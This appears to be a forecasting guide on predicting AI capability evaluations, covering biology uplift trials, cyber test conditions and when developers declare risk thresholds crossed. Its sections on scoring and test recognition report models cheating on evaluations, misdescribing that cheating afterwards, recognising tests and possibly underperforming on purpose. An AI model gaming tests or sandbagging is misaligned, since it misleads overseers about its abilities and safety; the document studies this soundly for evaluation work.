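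A single trial with a low result also makes anyone who tends to give low numbers look more accurate. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave lower probabilities than the domain experts to AI results that then occurred. The caution that may have hurt their accuracy there may also have helped them on this trial. Caution may still be right for trials, though. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters of social science experiments overestimate effects on average, so a forecaster would do well to start from a smaller effect than seems natural.

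Three months later, the institute told the respondents the result and asked again about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Among the 15 respondents who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent. The estimates also moved closer together, but by then the respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result.

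The institute also asked respondents how they would judge the risk if a repeat with newer models went differently. If 5 per cent of the internet group and 25 per cent of the group with models succeeded, the median risk estimate rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. If half of the participants succeeded, it was 1.3 per cent. In the institute's earlier study, experts had put the risk as high as 1.5 per cent when asked to suppose only that AI matched a team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. A fivefold improvement in real laboratory work is much stronger evidence of danger, so it should raise estimates more. The two surveys asked different people and defined the outbreak slightly differently, which may explain some of the discrepancy. The later respondents may also have taken high test scores for granted and found them less alarming.

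### What chance does to the result

In the trial's main result, four of the 77 people with a model finished, compared with five of the 76 without one. If one more person with a model had finished and one fewer without, the group with models would have had the higher completion rate, at 6.5 per cent compared with 5.3 per cent.

A forecaster can work out in advance how much chance could matter. Suppose the median forecast had been exactly right, so that each novice had a 12 per cent chance of finishing without a model and a 27 per cent chance with one. The true difference would be 15 percentage points, but the difference in any one trial would vary around it with a standard error of

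√(0.12 × 0.88/76 + 0.27 × 0.73/77) = 0.063,

or 6.3 points. In 95 trials out of 100, the observed difference would fall somewhere between about 3 and 27 points.

The trial used a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that chance alone would put the group with models at least this far ahead. The test would have found a significant difference only about 70 per cent of the time if the true rates were 12 and 27 per cent, and about a third of the time if they were the superforecasters' 8 and 16 per cent. Hong and colleagues had planned for a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect, but they had assumed a much larger one, 18.8 against 40.4 per cent.

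This changes the answer to a question such as "Will the trial find a significant benefit?" Someone who thought the models equally likely to have the 12-to-27 effect or none should have said about 37 per cent, not 50, because the trial could miss a real effect. The 37 per cent is the sum of 0.5 × 0.70 for a real effect that the trial detects and 0.5 × 0.03 for a false alarm.

In a numerical forecast, the variances from sampling error and from uncertainty about the true difference add together. If a forecaster's uncertainty about the true difference has a standard deviation of 10 points and sampling error has a standard deviation of 6.3, her uncertainty about the trial's result has a standard deviation of √(10² + 6.3²), or 11.8 points. Sampling error adds little here because she was already so uncertain about the true difference. If her standard deviation for the true difference were 3 points,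 her standard deviation for the result would be 7, more than double.

Chance does not explain the gap between the median forecast and the result for the group with models. If the true rate had been 27 per cent, four or fewer people would have finished in about one in a million trials. Even at the superforecasters' forecast of 16 per cent, this would have happened in about one in 280. The forecast for the internet group was much more consistent with the result. At a true rate of 12 per cent, five or fewer people would finish in about one in eleven trials.

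The trial provides much less evidence about how much a model multiplies a novice's chance of success. The completion rate with a model was 0.79 times the rate without one, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The median forecast implied a ratio of 27/12, or 2.25, which lies inside that interval. So the respondents were clearly wrong about how many novices would finish with a model, but they may not have been wrong about the ratio. Settling that would take a far bigger trial. If models raised the completion rate from 6.6 to 8.7 per cent, matching the pooled estimate of 1.32 times, organisers would need about 2,000 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase.

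### Trials at a computer

Trials that end in a written answer have found larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts working without models had scores on four of the sets, and the novices with models beat them on three.

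The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all of which the Active Site participants could also use. Better models therefore can't explain why the effect was so much larger than 1.42 times. The most likely explanation is that novices can submit a model's answer without understanding it. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them did, so the novices seem to have missed some good answers the models could have given. Time may also matter, because thirteen hours gives someone without a model little chance to catch up, whereas the laboratory participants had up to 156 hours.

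The estimate also rests on fewer people than its interval might suggest. Ten participants without scientific backgrounds did six of the eight problem sets, the written and multiple-choice ones, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, with scientific and programming backgrounds, did the two longer sets, typically one task each. Ten people can answer enough questions to give a precise average for themselves, but another ten might use the models quite differently.

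Developers' own trials have mostly tested planning, and Anthropic's have found that models help. In addition to the 2.53-fold improvement with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's 2026 documentation for Claude Mythos Preview reports a trial with 33 PhD-level biologists. Those with models scored 64% of the available marks on average, against 37% for those with only the internet, though the assessors judged even the best plan not fully workable. Zhang and colleagues say that some earlier trials had only eight to ten participants, so a forecaster should expect results from trials that small to vary erratically between models even if the true effect grows smoothly.

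| Trial | Participants | Work | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site, 2025 | 153 novices | Laboratory | Internet only | No significant effect; about 1.4 times per task |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | Internet only | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Novices | Written plan | Internet only | 2.53 times the score |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | 33 biologists | Written plan | Internet only | 0.64 against 0.37 |

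A newer design compares people using two different models, so no one has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a program for training models run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The task was AI research rather than weapons work, but the method would suit biology too. As fewer people work without AI, the difference between this year's model and last year's may become easier to measure than the effect of having AI at all, and a forecaster could then chain one year's result to the next.

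For a trial that marks written work, a forecaster can reasonably start with the model's own test score and subtract something for the performance users fail to get from the model. For laboratory work, the only sizeable precedent is an effect of around 1.4 times per task, and a forecaster needs a good reason to predict a much larger one.

### Forecasts for a repeat trial

A possible reason emerged in November 2026, when *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, reported a new analysis of the DNA task by SecureBio and RAND, a research organisation. The analysis used the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, which they could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, 56 requested the right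 ones, according to the original coding. Only 12 went on to finish the task, so a lack of manual skill seemed to be the main obstacle.

But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, some right and some wrong. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41 per cent) did. The models had often given bad advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer give it. Newer models also handled badly written prompts better.

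The forecast depends on what held people back. If it was poor manual skill, better models would change little, but if it was wrong answers, the effect could grow as fast as test scores. If all 60 had used the right pieces and method, and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have finished the DNA task, double the actual number. This estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. The number who finished all three tasks wouldn't have doubled unless enough of the additional people had also finished the other two. Only 14 of the 77 produced the virus, so without progress on that task too, at most 18 per cent could have finished all three.

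The Forecasting Research Institute's respondents forecast the results of a repeat trial before this analysis appeared. After learning the 2025 result, their median forecast was that 7 per cent of the group with models would finish if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. Half of them gave figures between 6 and 7.5 per cent for 2026, and between 8 and 15 per cent for 2030. The 2026 median would mean one or two more people finishing than in 2025. That looks a little low, given how much the models have improved and how much of the trouble with the DNA task came from the models' mistakes.

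Repeating the trial with the same number of participants would be a poor test of the forecast. If the true completion rate were 7 per cent, anywhere from 2 to 10 of 77 participants (3 to 13 per cent) might finish, and that range also includes the forecast for 2030. The narrow spread of the respondents' figures shows only that they agreed with each other. Someone forecasting the observed result should give a range several times as wide as that spread. Asking how many intermediate steps participants will complete would better show which forecasters are more accurate, although completing a step is further from the harm of concern.

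Active Site says it intends to repeat the study, but no results from a repeat appear to have come out by November 2026, when Rodriguez and colleagues were still writing about "future uplift studies". The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, by METR's account, and developers released four new frontier models during it. Righetti wants such trials about every six months, to check the question sets that developers run on each new model in between. Without a newer trial, a developer has to forecast how much its newest model helps a novice in the laboratory. If nobody runs the trial with 2026 models, the 7 per cent forecast will never resolve.

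## How test conditions change the result

A forecaster can judge a model's ability correctly and still get its reported score wrong, because the score also depends on how the testers run the test. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the best models had an 80 per cent time horizon of roughly two hours on its cyber tasks with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and 14 hours with a budget of 50 million. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, it takes about 13 months to grow sevenfold, so a forecast that was right for one budget would be more than a year out for the other.

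### Budgets, attempts and safeguards

Testers limit the token budget to save money and to compare models fairly. AISI also keeps its 2.5-million-token limit because without it, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. But the limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because AISI found that doubling the time a task takes a person multiplies the tokens a model needs by about 1.6 to 2.

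Newer models also gain more from a large token budget than older ones do, so a larger budget steepens the trend as well as raising individual results. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend line is about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. At that ratio, a doubling time of 4.7 months at the small budget would shorten to 2.9 months at the large one, and the horizon would grow about seventeenfold in a year instead of sixfold.

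A forecaster can sometimes convert a score from one token budget to another. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security firm Irregular, reports that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, and AISI warns that such a rise could take a model across a capability threshold. The increase from 2 million to 50 million is 4.6 doublings, which works out at about 5.4 points each, so the same model should manage about 17 or 18 per cent with 10 million. An attacker could easily afford the 50 million budget, since the average run at that size cost around $10.

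This conversion does not work everywhere. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier models on five benchmarks with far more tokens than usual. The table compares results at the top of the usual token range with results at the larger budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
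| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems. On HealthBench, a token budget more than 600 times the usual one made almost no difference. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program it has written. If that is right, token budgets should matter more for hacking tests than for written biology questions.

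The number of attempts also affects the score. McFadyen and colleagues let the models submit many answers to the same question and counted the best one. This raised scores by 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark, compared with counting only the first answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was right and 9 when they weren't. Feedback is a fair condition in many cyber tests, because a real attacker can often see whether a break-in has worked. It may be less realistic in biological tests, since someone growing a virus may wait days to find out whether an attempt has worked.

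Testers also have to decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. A model that could answer 80 per cent of a set of biology questions, but refuses a quarter of them regardless of difficulty, scores 60 per cent. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Bryce Cai of SecureBio says that models, "at least those that don't refuse", can match the median human expert on a set of practical biology tasks. Forecasters should assume that safeguards are off when predicting what a model can do, and on when predicting what the public can get from it.

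The target's defences can matter as much as the attacker's budget. In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported an average success rate of 100 per cent on two groups of individual cyber tasks, but no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". In December, AISI reported that the same model had solved Zero Energy, a network that AISI also describes as hardened. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), that network had automated defences but no security staff to respond, and AISI had turned off a Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. A forecast that Astra would "break into a hardened network in 2026" could therefore be right by AISI's test and wrong by Irregular's.

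### Thirty-two steps in a row

Many cyber evaluations give full marks only for a complete attack. If an attack has 32 steps and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole attack succeeds with probability *p*³²:

- at 0.90 per step, 3 per cent
- at 0.95, 19 per cent
- at 0.98, 52 per cent

Small errors in estimating the success rate per step therefore lead to large errors in estimating the chance of a complete attack. A forecaster who is sure that the success rate per step is between 93 and 97 per cent can conclude only that the chance of a complete attack is between 10 and 38 per cent.

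The Last Ones is an AISI test that simulates an attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. In April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in three of its ten attempts, becoming the first model to finish. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten. A checkpoint is a version of the model saved at one point in its training, and the developer may send testers several under the same name.

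Under the simple formula, finishing three times in ten takes a success rate of 96.3 per cent per step, and finishing six times in ten takes 98.4 per cent, so an improvement of about two percentage points per step would double the number of complete attacks. Chance could also have produced the difference between the two checkpoints. If they were equally good and finished nine of the 20 attempts between them, the newer one would finish six or more of those nine about 18 per cent of the time. But the newer checkpoint also finished AISI's other simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and the older one never finished it. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real, and a question about "Mythos Preview" could have had different answers in April and May.

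The average number of completed steps provides a check on the formula. If a run ended at the first failure, the expected number of completed steps would be *p* + *p*² + … + *p*³². Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which implies a *p* of about 0.953 and a 22 per cent chance of finishing an attempt, but it finished none of ten. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, which implies a *p* of about 0.976 and a 46 per cent chance of finishing, but AISI observed 30 per cent. Both models finished less often than the formula predicts, though ten attempts are too few to rule out bad luck in either case.

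One explanation is that the steps aren't equally hard. If a model easily completes the first half of an attack and then reaches a step it can't do, it will average 16 steps and never finish. Mythos Preview's April failure on Cooling Tower was an example. The simulation is meant to test attacks on industrial equipment, but the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came before the equipment, so the result was weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

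A model can also retry a failed step while it has tokens left. If each try works 70 per cent of the time, the chance of completing all 32 steps is 5 per cent with two tries allowed per step, 42 per cent with three and 77 per cent with four. This helps explain why no model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Finally, some runs go better than others from the start, perhaps because the model chooses a good plan. If half the runs have a success rate of 99 per cent per step and half have 91, the average is 95, but 39 per cent of runs finish, compared with 19 per cent if every run had the average rate. Assuming that steps are independent can therefore make a forecast of complete attacks too high or too low. The average number of steps completed is usually easier to predict than the share of runs that finish. A forecaster who predicts both can later see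 whether she misjudged the model's general progress or only its chance of completing the last few steps.

### Faulty tests and tests that are too easy

Some tests contain mistakes that make a correct forecast look wrong. AISI once ran a cyber task that was impossible to solve because the testers had set it up incorrectly. One impossible task hardly changes the score on a large set, but AISI has only six tasks that take people eight hours or more. If one of those were impossible, even a perfect model would score 83 per cent.

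The set-up error on Zero Energy made that test easier because the models could reach protected systems directly, without first having to break into the network. AISI presumably based its forecast on the network as designed, but the error is unlikely to fully explain why the prediction failed. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report on AISI's announcement, says that AISI had kept raising its forecasts through 2026 and that models still advanced faster. The next version will test models starting both outside and inside the network, which should show how much the error helped them.

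A test can also be too easy to distinguish between the best models, and published biology question sets reached this point quickly. Ho and Berg found that models mostly scored below human experts in early 2023 on the sets they examined. By June 2025, models scored clearly above the experts and close to full marks on most of them. Developers took biology questions most often from LAB-Bench (which includes ProtocolQA), WMDP (a set on hazardous knowledge), and the Virology Capabilities Test. Of these three, only the Virology Capabilities Test still left much room for improvement.

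Once models score about 95 per cent on a benchmark, forecasting the next model's score is easy and almost pointless, because even a far more capable model will score about the same. Correct forecasts on such questions shouldn't count for much in a forecaster's record. Developers may also stop running the test, in which case a forecast made a year ahead never resolves.

When a model scores near the maximum on a test, its exact ability can be hard to measure, but a yes-or-no forecast can sometimes still be resolved. Think Fast, a set of tests, measured the time horizon of models that answer without writing out any reasoning. Its median prediction, based on data up to April 2026, was that this horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028, and it estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* then found that Astra scored at least 98 per cent on 10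 of the set's 37 benchmarks, so the usual curve no longer fitted well. The paper could only place Astra's horizon between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. That range shows that a model passed seven minutes well before 2028, but not whether one has reached 30.

### Which people the model has to beat

Developers and governments often compare AI systems' results with people's. In December 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). How impressive that is depends on who the researchers were, whether the questions were in their own field, and how much time and help they had.

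The choice of human comparison group can move the date of a result by more than a year. On the Virology Capabilities Test, models passed the median virologist about 14 months before o3 matched the best team. A 2023 forecast that AI would "reach expert level in virology" in early 2025 would be right if expert level meant the best team, but about 14 months late if it meant the median virologist.

Time horizons depend on a human comparison too, and AISI has timed only a few people on its six longest tasks. If people actually took half as long as AISI estimates, a model with a measured horizon near the length of those tasks would have a real horizon about half as long. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, that error would make a forecast of when models reach a given horizon appear wrong by nearly five months.

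### When models exploit the scoring

A model can get a high score without having the ability the test is meant to measure. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as breaking the rules of a task or going outside its permitted scope to reach the goal. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some of AISI's cyber tests. More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less often, so a forecaster can't predict the rate of cheating from a capability trend. AISI thinks the rate depends largely on how the developer trained the model.

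Testers also can't rely on asking the model afterwards whether it cheated. When AISI asked, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI instead has people read the records of each published evaluation, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated its results. A tester with a week before release may not have time to do this.

When testers detect cheating, they still have to decide how to score it. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for something it didn't do, while counting it as a failure may be too harsh, since the model might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Leaving out the affected attempts may discard results on the tasks that reveal most about the best models, even though it seems fairer.

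This choice made METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol almost impossible to interpret. METR (2026) found that the model cheated at a higher rate than any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. It calculated the model's 50 per cent time horizon in three ways.

| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
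| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. That gap is 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months or so. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a horizon of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

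Suppose a forecaster had given an 80 per cent range of 15 to 60 hours. Her interval score, where lower is better, would be 82 if the result was 11.3 hours, 155 if it was 71, and more than 2,100 if it was over 270. Her range would be too high under the rule that gave 11.3 hours and too low under the other two. Unless the question specified the rule, skill at judging AI progress would not have helped her predict which one would be used.

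A question that named METR's usual rule would have had an answer. But METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, so the forecaster's score would still be weak evidence of how well she had predicted the model's ability. It would be fairest to declare the question ambiguous. METR did conclude more broadly, partly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. A forecast of that conclusion, rather than of a number of hours, could be graded.

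### When a model recognises a test

Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and may then behave differently than in ordinary use. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation it was in. Wang and Soni reported for Reuters that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that such awareness creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". In a September 2026 revision of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI advised readers to interpret the absence of failures in its alignment tests alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

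These statements are mainly about whether a model behaves safely rather than how capable it is. For a capability forecast, the concern is that a model might do less than its best when it recognises a dangerous-capability test, and so score too low. This is much harder to allow for than a small budget, because testers can raise the budget and measure the difference, but they can't easily rerun the test with certainty that the model won't recognise it. A forecaster therefore has little basis for subtracting a fixed number of points. She can reasonably lower the bottom of her range for the reported score, and be slower to treat a surprisingly low score as proof that the model lacks the ability.

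### What to write down with the forecast

Besides the test version, deadline and other details that any forecasting question has to fix, a forecast of a test result should state the conditions it assumes:

- the model and, if known, the checkpoint, and whether its safeguards are on
- the tokens allowed per attempt, the number of attempts, which attempt counts, and whether the model learns if an answer is right
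- the tools and access the model starts with, and what defences it faces
- the number of tasks, the highest achievable score, and what happens if someone finds a fault
- whether a complete task is the only success, or partial progress counts
- who the human comparison group are, how many took part, and under what conditions
- how the testers will look for cheating and score it, and what happens if they call their own result unreliable

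Forecasters often won't know the test conditions in advance, but they can make a separate forecast for each likely set-up and combine them. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the testers will allow 2.5 million tokens per task and a 40 per cent chance that they will allow 50 million. If she gives the model a 30 per cent chance of passing with the smaller budget and a 70 per cent chance with the larger, her overall forecast is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 46 per cent. When the result comes out, she can score her forecast for the budget the testers used, and separately score her forecast of which budget they would choose.

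## Predicting when a developer will declare a threshold crossed

A forecaster can predict a model's evaluation scores correctly and still be wrong about whether its developer will declare a threshold crossed. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, but OpenAI judged it to be below High capability in biology that same month. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice as much as that level requires.

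### Judgement, saturated tests and incentives

Before releasing a model, developers can't directly measure what people could do with it, and the tests, trials and expert opinions they rely on may conflict. When Anthropic explained its February 2026 policy rewrite, it acknowledged that thresholds had proved blurrier than it expected.

Evidence about whether a model has crossed a threshold often gets weaker as models approach it. In its August 2026 risk report, one of its regular public assessments of the dangers from its models, Anthropic concluded that it had not met its threshold for AI-assisted research. SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident of this than before. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) attributes the lower confidence to models having saturated Anthropic's best task-based research tests. Without useful results from those tests, the next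 decision would depend more on opinion.

Developers also have reasons to delay a declaration, since it may require them to build expensive safeguards, hold back a release, or explain to customers why the model now refuses some of their questions. But once the safeguards are ready, declaring early does little harm compared with releasing a dangerous model without them. An outsider who hears that a developer has finished its safeguards should therefore consider a declaration more likely, even without new test results.

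Anthropic will probably declare a threshold crossed sooner than it would have under its original policy, because a declaration no longer threatens to stop its work. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before reaching the next level. Under the current policy, Anthropic doesn't promise to follow its most demanding recommendations unilaterally.

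### How sure the developer has to be

Suppose two developers agree about the evidence, and both estimate that the chance their best model is above a threshold starts at zero and rises by five percentage points a month. If one declares the threshold crossed when the chance reaches 10 per cent and the other waits until it reaches 50 per cent, the first will declare in month 2 and the second in month 10.

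The higher standard also makes the date depend more on the speed of progress. If the chance could rise by 4 to 7 percentage points a month, the first developer would declare the threshold crossed after 1.4 to 2.5 months and the second after 7.1 to 12.5 months. For a developer known to act on small probabilities, a forecaster can therefore predict the date roughly with only a rough estimate of progress.

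In practice, developers mostly decide whether a threshold has been crossed when they have a new model to assess. If new models arrive in months 1, 5, 9 and 13, and their respective chances of being above the threshold are 5, 25, 45 and 65 per cent, the first developer declares in month 5 and the second in month 13. The forecaster therefore also has to predict the release schedule, because one postponed model can delay a declaration by months.

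If a forecaster doesn't know which standard the developer uses, her probability that it will declare a threshold crossed can be much higher than her probability that the model is above the threshold. Suppose she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the developer declares once the probability of being above the threshold reaches 10 per cent, and a 30 per cent chance that it waits until 50 per cent. If the model in month 6 has a 30 per cent chance of being above the threshold, then, leaving release dates aside, there is a 70 per cent chance that the developer has already declared.

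Existing frameworks don't attach a probability to "cannot rule out", which could mean 5 per cent to one safety team and 30 per cent to another. Forecasters have to estimate each developer's figure from what that developer has done before.

### OpenAI's ratings for biology and hacking

OpenAI gave its first clear warning in February 2025, in the system card for its Deep Research agent. It described its models as "on the cusp" of giving beginners real help in making biological threats that already exist, and expected them to cross the High threshold in the near future. The prediction came true in under five months, but not with the next major model, o3, in April.

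ChatGPT agent could use a web browser and other tools by itself, so some of the change between April and July may have come from greater ability. OpenAI's own explanation suggests that caution mattered more. In July, the company said it would act as if the model had the dangerous ability, without claiming to have found it.

The cyber ratings followed a similar path at first. In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. On 5 February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, again as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and on 1 September it named Astra as its first model at that level.

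The step from High to Critical took less than seven months. A forecaster who had read only the definitions of the two levels might easily have expected it to take years. Extrapolating the trend in cyber time horizons would have helped only a little. At AISI's February doubling time of 4.7 months, they would have grown less than threefold between the two declarations, and there is no published rule for how much growth separates the two levels.

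By August, OpenAI had said it could not rule out Critical, so a formal determination within weeks was likely, and predicting one took no special skill. A forecast would have been more useful in the spring.

### Anthropic's weapons thresholds

Anthropic also gave notice in the February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that there was a substantial probability its next model would need ASL-3 protections. It activated the protections in May for that model, Claude Opus 4.

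Anthropic has kept these protections on its strongest models ever since, so forecasters have little left to predict about CB-1, the lower of its two weapons thresholds. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and it raised its assessment of the risk from non-novel weapons. A forecaster who correctly predicted that the safeguards would be activated could therefore still have been too confident about how well they would work.

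The higher threshold, now called CB-2, has been much harder to predict. In November 2025, Anthropic warned in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card that ruling out the next weapons threshold might soon become difficult or impossible. In June 2026, it wrote that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups, but judged the model to be below CB-2. Claude Mythos 5.2 was still below the threshold that November, which FutureSearch attributes to the model's persistent errors of scientific judgement.

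The threshold changed after the 2025 warning, so the warning may be less of a false alarm than it looks. The warning concerned CBRN-4, which was then defined by helping moderately resourced states rather than replacing scarce specialists. A model that could "significantly help" well-resourced groups might well have met the old wording, or at least left the developer unable to rule that out.

### The AI research threshold in November 2026

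Anthropic's latest determination concerns a different danger, that AI systems could speed up AI research so much that models improve faster than the company can make them safe. Zinner (2026) writes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that this threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles, so that models improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier rate.

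The doubling counts only if automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, and if the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects such a doubling.

Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough to cross Anthropic's threshold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The measured pace of progress had less than doubled. A forecaster who relied on the staff's estimate would have thought Anthropic was far past the threshold.

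In August, Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was below a factor of two, but the private version it gave METR was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models of 15 July might plausibly have crossed the threshold already, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

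METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then examined the company's position that month. The Indian Express reports the main result, that since October 2025 scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including unreleased models had raised the estimate from about 1.7.

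With an estimate of 1.9, whether a developer declares the threshold crossed depends on its standard of proof. If we treat the interval as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40 per cent chance that the true figure is above 2. A developer that acts at 10 per cent would declare, while one that acts at 50 per cent would wait. The result also depends on the baseline. If AI had already made research 10 per cent faster during the earlier period, the pace would be 1.9 × 1.1, or 2.09 times what it would have been without AI.

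An average over the past year is also a poor measure of the current pace. An average of 1.9 times the old rate could mean that the pace is now 2.8 times the old rate, if progress sped up steadily over the year, or 1.9 times, if it jumped to the new rate at the start. Letting Anthropic act on what it expects avoids a year's wait to find out which is right, but the decision then depends on the company's own forecasts.

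Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it described its position in a prospectus and two amendments. The table also includes the system card that was released between the amendments.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| 26 October, prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November, first amendment | It had missed such an acceleration before; it "may imminently meet" the threshold; it had not found any current model to be over it |
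| 9 November, Mythos 5.2 system card | It did not consider that model to have met the threshold, but was uncertain |
| 10 November, second amendment | It had met the threshold, judging by expected models and its overall rate of progress |

News reports match Zinner's quotations from the amendments. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* relays TechCrunch's account of the first, and Playtech's Romanian-language *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* relays Gizmodo's account of the second.

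The statements of 9 and 10 November are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall progress. But they seem to reflect a different standard of proof from the one Anthropic used in 2025, when uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 was enough to activate protections for that model. For the AI research threshold, neither a "plausible" crossing in August nor an uncertain assessment of Mythos 5.2 was enough for a declaration. A forecaster who relied on how Anthropic had handled its weapons threshold would probably have expected the declaration about three months too early.

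She might also have looked for the determination in the wrong place. On 5 November, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, promised a report "in the coming weeks" on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The determination appeared five days later in the risk section of a stock-market document, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

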